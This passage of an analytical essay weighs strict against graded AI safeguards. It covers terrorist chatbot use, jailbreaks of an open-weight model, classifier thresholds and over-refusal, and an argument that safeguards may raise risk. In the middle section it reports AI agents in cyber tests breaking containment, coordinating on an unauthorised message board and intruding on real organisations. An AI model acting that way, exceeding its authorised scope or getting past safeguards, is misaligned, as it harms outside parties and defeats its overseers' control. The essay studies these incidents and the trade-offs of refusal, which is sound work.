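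Juelich relied on what former members told her, and they may have overestimated what the chatbots contributed. Her study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI made possible any attack that wouldn't have happened otherwise. It also doesn't show how current safeguards would perform. Most of the use she describes dates from 2024, although Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that it continued as recently as mid-2025. AI companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since. Developers also protect some subjects much better than others, so a group that got advice on conventional explosives wouldn't necessarily have got help with a pathogen.

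The study is therefore strong evidence that organised, hostile groups will keep looking for ways past safeguards, but weak evidence that a jailbreak leads to catastrophe. Some of the former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI remained conventional. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that AI is more likely to act as a "force multiplier" than to bring new kinds of attack.

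A force multiplier can still kill many people. The conflict has caused about 43,000 deaths, according to ASIS International. If AI made a conflict of that size 5% deadlier, more than 2,000 additional people would die, though no single answer would be catastrophic. Neither a rule about single prompts nor a severity scale based on the worst thing each jailbreak unlocked would account for this harm.

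### Break-ins without a malicious prompt

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations even though no user had asked them to and nobody had planted instructions for them to find.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the outside world. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

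On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. The incidents went back to April. In one, a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported.

The people running these tests wanted the models to hack, but only within the tests. Both companies were relying on containment to enforce that limit, and it failed. A classifier that looks for malicious users would have had little reason to block the instructions, because they came from the developer's own staff and had a legitimate purpose. Refusal training couldn't have helped much either, since a model that refuses to hack can't take a hacking test.

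The strict standard covers these incidents if it applies to outcomes, but the idea of a single prompt fits them badly. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents influenced one another over several days, and what they did can't be traced to a single message. A developer could pass every jailbreak test described so far and still have the same accident. To prevent it, the developer would need working limits on what agents can reach, and tests of what they do when an ordinary task gives them a reason to exceed those limits.

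Neither incident came close to a catastrophe, but both show that an agent following an instruction can carry out a real intrusion without a human attacker. OpenAI has since shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September.

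## What strictness costs, and what it achieves while weaker models exist

The more damage a jailbroken model could do, the more reason its developer has to make the safeguards strict. But strict safeguards also stop people who mean no harm, and an attacker who can't get past them may switch to a different model.

### What Fable 5's users gave up

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It admitted that it had made them stricter than ideal so that it could release the model quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

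The average hides large differences between users. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that a 5% rate is comfortable for questions and answers but more of a problem for an eight-hour autonomous job. Suppose each request has an independent 0.5% chance of triggering the safeguards. A chat of ten requests would have about a 5% chance of triggering them at least once, and a job of 400 requests about an 87% chance. The subject of the requests matters even more. A novelist might never see a fallback to the weaker model, while a biologist would have seen one on most work questions.

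Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company's tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user significant help that was unavailable elsewhere, and dangerous biology often looks like ordinary medicine. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

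On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one retrained on a new list of permitted and restricted topics, which it had rewritten with advice from various experts. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. It still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that biologists therefore can't yet use Fable 5 for professional research or drug development.

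So by the company's own later judgement, most of the original biology fallbacks were unnecessary. But the announcement gives no figure for dangerous requests that the new classifier misses, so it is unclear whether the improvement came entirely from more accurate classification or partly from accepting more risk.

The most serious reported downside of strictness is that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak, according to a July *Wall Street Journal* article. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* and Digital Trends both repeat the story, but neither names the model or describes any effect on the response to the outbreak.

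The model may not have been Fable 5. The CDC's *Transcript* (2026) of a briefing on its hantavirus response is dated 24 June, and by then the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days. It is also unclear how the researchers were able to use Claude, since NOTUS reported earlier in the year that the CDC's parent department was cutting off its employees' access. The story is plausible, because a classifier usually has no information about whether a question about a dangerous virus comes from someone at a health agency. But there is too little evidence behind it to show that strict safeguards harmed public health.

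### Why rare attackers make strictness expensive

Suppose a service receives a million biology requests, 100 of them from attackers. Its developer has to choose the danger score, from 0 to 100, above which the classifier blocks a request. The counts in this table are invented.

| Blocks scores above | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Extra harmless requests blocked per extra attack stopped |
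|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 500 | 8 |
| 70 | 20 | 5,000 | 225 |
| 50 | 5 | 50,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 | 1 | 300,000 | 62,500 |

Each step down stops fewer additional attacks and blocks many more honest users. Because attackers are rare, nearly everyone the classifier blocks is innocent, even at moderate settings. At a threshold of 50, about one blocked request in 530 is an attack. If there were ten attackers instead of 100, the figures in the last column would be ten times higher.

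Whether the strictest setting is worthwhile depends on the expected harm from a missed attack. Suppose a wrongly blocked request costs the user $1 in lost time, and a catastrophe costs $10 billion. If one missed attack in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe, stopping an attack is worth $1 million on average, and even the last step in the table is worth taking. If only one in ten million does, stopping an attack is worth $1,000, and the developer should leave the threshold at 70. This is a good reason to be much stricter about pathogens than about, say, conventional fraud.

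The example overstates how well the classifier stops attacks, because real attackers reword blocked requests and try again. It may also overstate the cost to users, since a fallback to a slightly weaker model often wastes less than a dollar's worth of their time. A developer can also ease the trade-off by building a better classifier, which misses fewer attacks at every level of over-refusal. Anthropic presents its August update as such an improvement.

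Tests of real models show a similar pattern. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. It scores 26 models from 0 to 100 on how much dangerous help they give and on how often they refuse the harmless prompts. Lower is better on both scores.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
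|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |

The risk score for OpenAI's o1 was about 45 points lower than Gemini's, and its over-refusal score was less than 4 points higher. Claude's risk score was only about 8 points lower than o1's, but its over-refusal score was almost 17 points higher. These are different models, all now old, rather than one model at different settings. The comparison still suggests that a weakly guarded model can become much safer while refusing only slightly more harmless requests, but that going further means refusing many more.

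### Attackers can use another model

An attacker blocked by the classifier might open another company's chatbot or download an open-weight model, a possibility the analysis so far leaves out. In the threshold example, if 99 out of 100 blocked attackers got equally good help elsewhere, stopping an attack would be worth $10,000 instead of $1 million. The strictest setting would then cost users more than it saved.

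Weakly guarded alternatives do exist. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request the team made directly. Under three simple attacks, it gave harmful help 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including biological weapons and cyber attacks, and kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. One of the attacks was a jailbreak already published for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one without changes.

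The team attacked the model through DeepSeek's online service. The company could still protect that service with filters, but it can't repair or recall the copies people have downloaded.

How much an attacker loses by switching to such a model depends on how far it trails the best closed models. Several organisations have estimated this gap in months, using different methods. They include CAISI, the US government's testing body; the UK AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*; and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, in *Open-weight models*.

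| Estimate | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a range of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open-weight models, on a general index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, on the same tasks | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models in cyber | 6–7 months |

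The two estimates for the same DeepSeek model differ by three months, so none of these figures is precise. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Corrected for this, Epoch AI's general estimate could be closer to eight months than four. But the British institute used its own cyber tasks and still found a gap of four to five months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations.

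If the lag stays between four and eight months, an open-weight model will match Fable 5 between October 2026 and February 2027. After that, strict safeguards on Fable 5 would do little to stop anyone able to run the open-weight model, unless its developer removed the dangerous knowledge before release.

### What strict safeguards still achieve

A few months' lead matters because the newest dangerous abilities usually appear first in closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model whose developer planned to release the weights, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. In biology, Anthropic reported in June that its Mythos-class models could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models could, although it hadn't trained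 them for the task. Gene therapy researchers need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. An attacker who needed this skill in June couldn't have got equivalent help from an older chatbot.

Strictness therefore helps most where a model can do things that freely available models can't. A developer gains little by withholding help that any open-weight model would give, as Anthropic argued about the Amazon bypass. It gains much more by guarding the newest abilities tightly and relaxing the rules as other models catch up. Users would also lose access to fewer answers, and for less time. The weakness of this policy is that attackers may find out that rival models have caught up before the developer does.

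Delay also helps defenders if they use the time. While only closed models can find a certain kind of software flaw, companies with vetted access can look for those flaws and fix them. But a fix doesn't protect users until it reaches their computers, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A six-month lead helps defenders far less if software companies take weeks to deliver each fix.

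Over-refusal also reduces this benefit. If a classifier blocks security engineers as readily as criminals, the engineers can't use the model during the months of delay to make their software safer before an open-weight model arrives. Delay works best when defenders get the restricted abilities early. It probably helps less in biology, because developing a vaccine or setting up checks on DNA orders can easily take longer than the lead lasts.

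Switching between commercial models is easier to prevent. When one company strengthens its safeguards, an attacker can move to the company with the weakest ones, and FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how much safeguards can differ. Suppose three equally capable models cost $50, $300 and $14,000 to jailbreak. Raising the highest cost to $1 million would still leave a model that can be jailbroken for $50, while raising all three to at least $14,000 would make the cheapest jailbreak 280 times as expensive. A minimum standard for every company may therefore achieve more than a very strict rule for the leading company alone.

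A minimum standard for commercial services could cover companies that host open-weight models for others, though not models that people run themselves. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many would-be attackers depend on a host. A well-funded group could still buy the hardware, and someone in another country could run a hosting service that ignores the rules.

### Whether safeguards make releases riskier

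Even safeguards that work might do harm if they encourage developers to build and release more dangerous systems. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make this argument with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so an onlooker who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

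1. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle, and invite readers who reject the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't apply the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising instruments doesn't lead to more dangerous ones.

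Fable 5 fits the third premise better than most AI products. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first Mythos model only to selected organisations, and said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. In June Anthropic judged that they were and released Fable 5 to the public, which by its own account it wouldn't have done without those safeguards.

The safeguards, however, let more people use the model without making it more powerful. Whether that raised the risk depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000 if only vetted organisations have the model, one in 1,000 if the public has it with strong safeguards, and one in 100 if the public has it with none. The safeguards then cut the risk tenfold if Anthropic would have released the model anyway, but raised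 it tenfold if Anthropic would have kept the model restricted. Anthropic's conduct in April suggests it would have kept the model restricted, at least for a while.

But if a rival would have offered the public similar abilities a few months later with weaker protection, withholding Fable 5 would have avoided only a few months of risk. Cappelen and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that safety measures can speed up the whole field. If AI seems safe, it attracts more money, and the most dangerous systems arrive sooner.

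Their first premise is easier to dispute. A jailbreak isn't a failure in their sense, since people can break a safeguard without anyone dying, as happened with Fable 5. A long future doesn't guarantee a disaster either. If the yearly chance of one were 1% now and halved every year, the total chance would stay below 2% forever. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety can't keep improving like this, because it depends on fallible people such as programmers and regulators. They also argue that achieving near-perfect safety is much harder than causing damage, as hitting a tiny bullseye is harder than hitting the wall. If the risk fell to one in 1,000 a year and no further, a disaster would come eventually, but the average wait would be 1,000 years. A society might reasonably accept that in return for the benefits, although Cappelen and colleagues would answer that the disaster would be worse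 because it came later.

The comparison with the climber also assumes that an early fall ends the climb, as a broken leg would. AI developers have so far carried on after failures, and Fable 5 was back within three weeks of its suspension. If development continues after a small early disaster, the damage from that disaster adds to the later damage instead of replacing it. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved. They agree that we should save the village, even though the first attack will then be larger, but reply that AI is less predictable and that an early disaster might make a later one less likely. This is possible, but it is a weak reason to leave a model unprotected.

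Their biggest concession is about safeguards that both prevent a fall and soften it, like handles fixed to the rock, which may be a good idea even if the climber gets higher. Limits on what an agent can do work this way, because they still apply after a jailbreak. Refusal training is more like chalk, because it gives no protection once someone has got past it. The argument therefore shows the danger of relying on safeguards whose failure nobody could contain when deciding to release a model, but it doesn't show that developers should weaken their safeguards. It is a good reason to ask, before each release, what would happen if the safeguards failed.

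### Who pays under each standard

The strict standard and the graded one distribute these costs differently.

| Cost | Strict standard | Graded standard |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked harmless requests | Falls heavily on biologists, doctors and security engineers | Falls on the same people, but less often |
| Dangerous answers that get through | Falls on the public, but less often | Falls on the public more often |
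| Testing and repair | Developers pay mostly before release | Developers pay mostly after release |
| Monitoring | Customers give up some privacy | Customers probably give up more, because the developer relies on catching misuse afterwards |
| Delay | Everyone waits longer for new models | People wait less |

The people the strict standard burdens mostly know it and can do something about it. A biologist blocked by Fable 5 can use the answer from Opus 5, try another company's model or apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which Anthropic gives professionals looser biology safeguards. This is easier for someone at a large company than for a student or a researcher at a small institute. The standard also burdens some people who never use AI, such as patients who wait longer for a drug.

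Vetting can reduce these drawbacks but not remove them, because a person's purpose is often hard to establish. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which it had blocked accounts over possible biological weapons work. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of it may have been gain-of-function work, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities and is also done in legitimate laboratories.

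The graded standard puts more of the burden on people who have no say in it and may never learn of the risk. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI's executives told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about making poisons and biological weapons since the summer of 2025, and some received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't tell the police, and Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* notes that no US law required it to.
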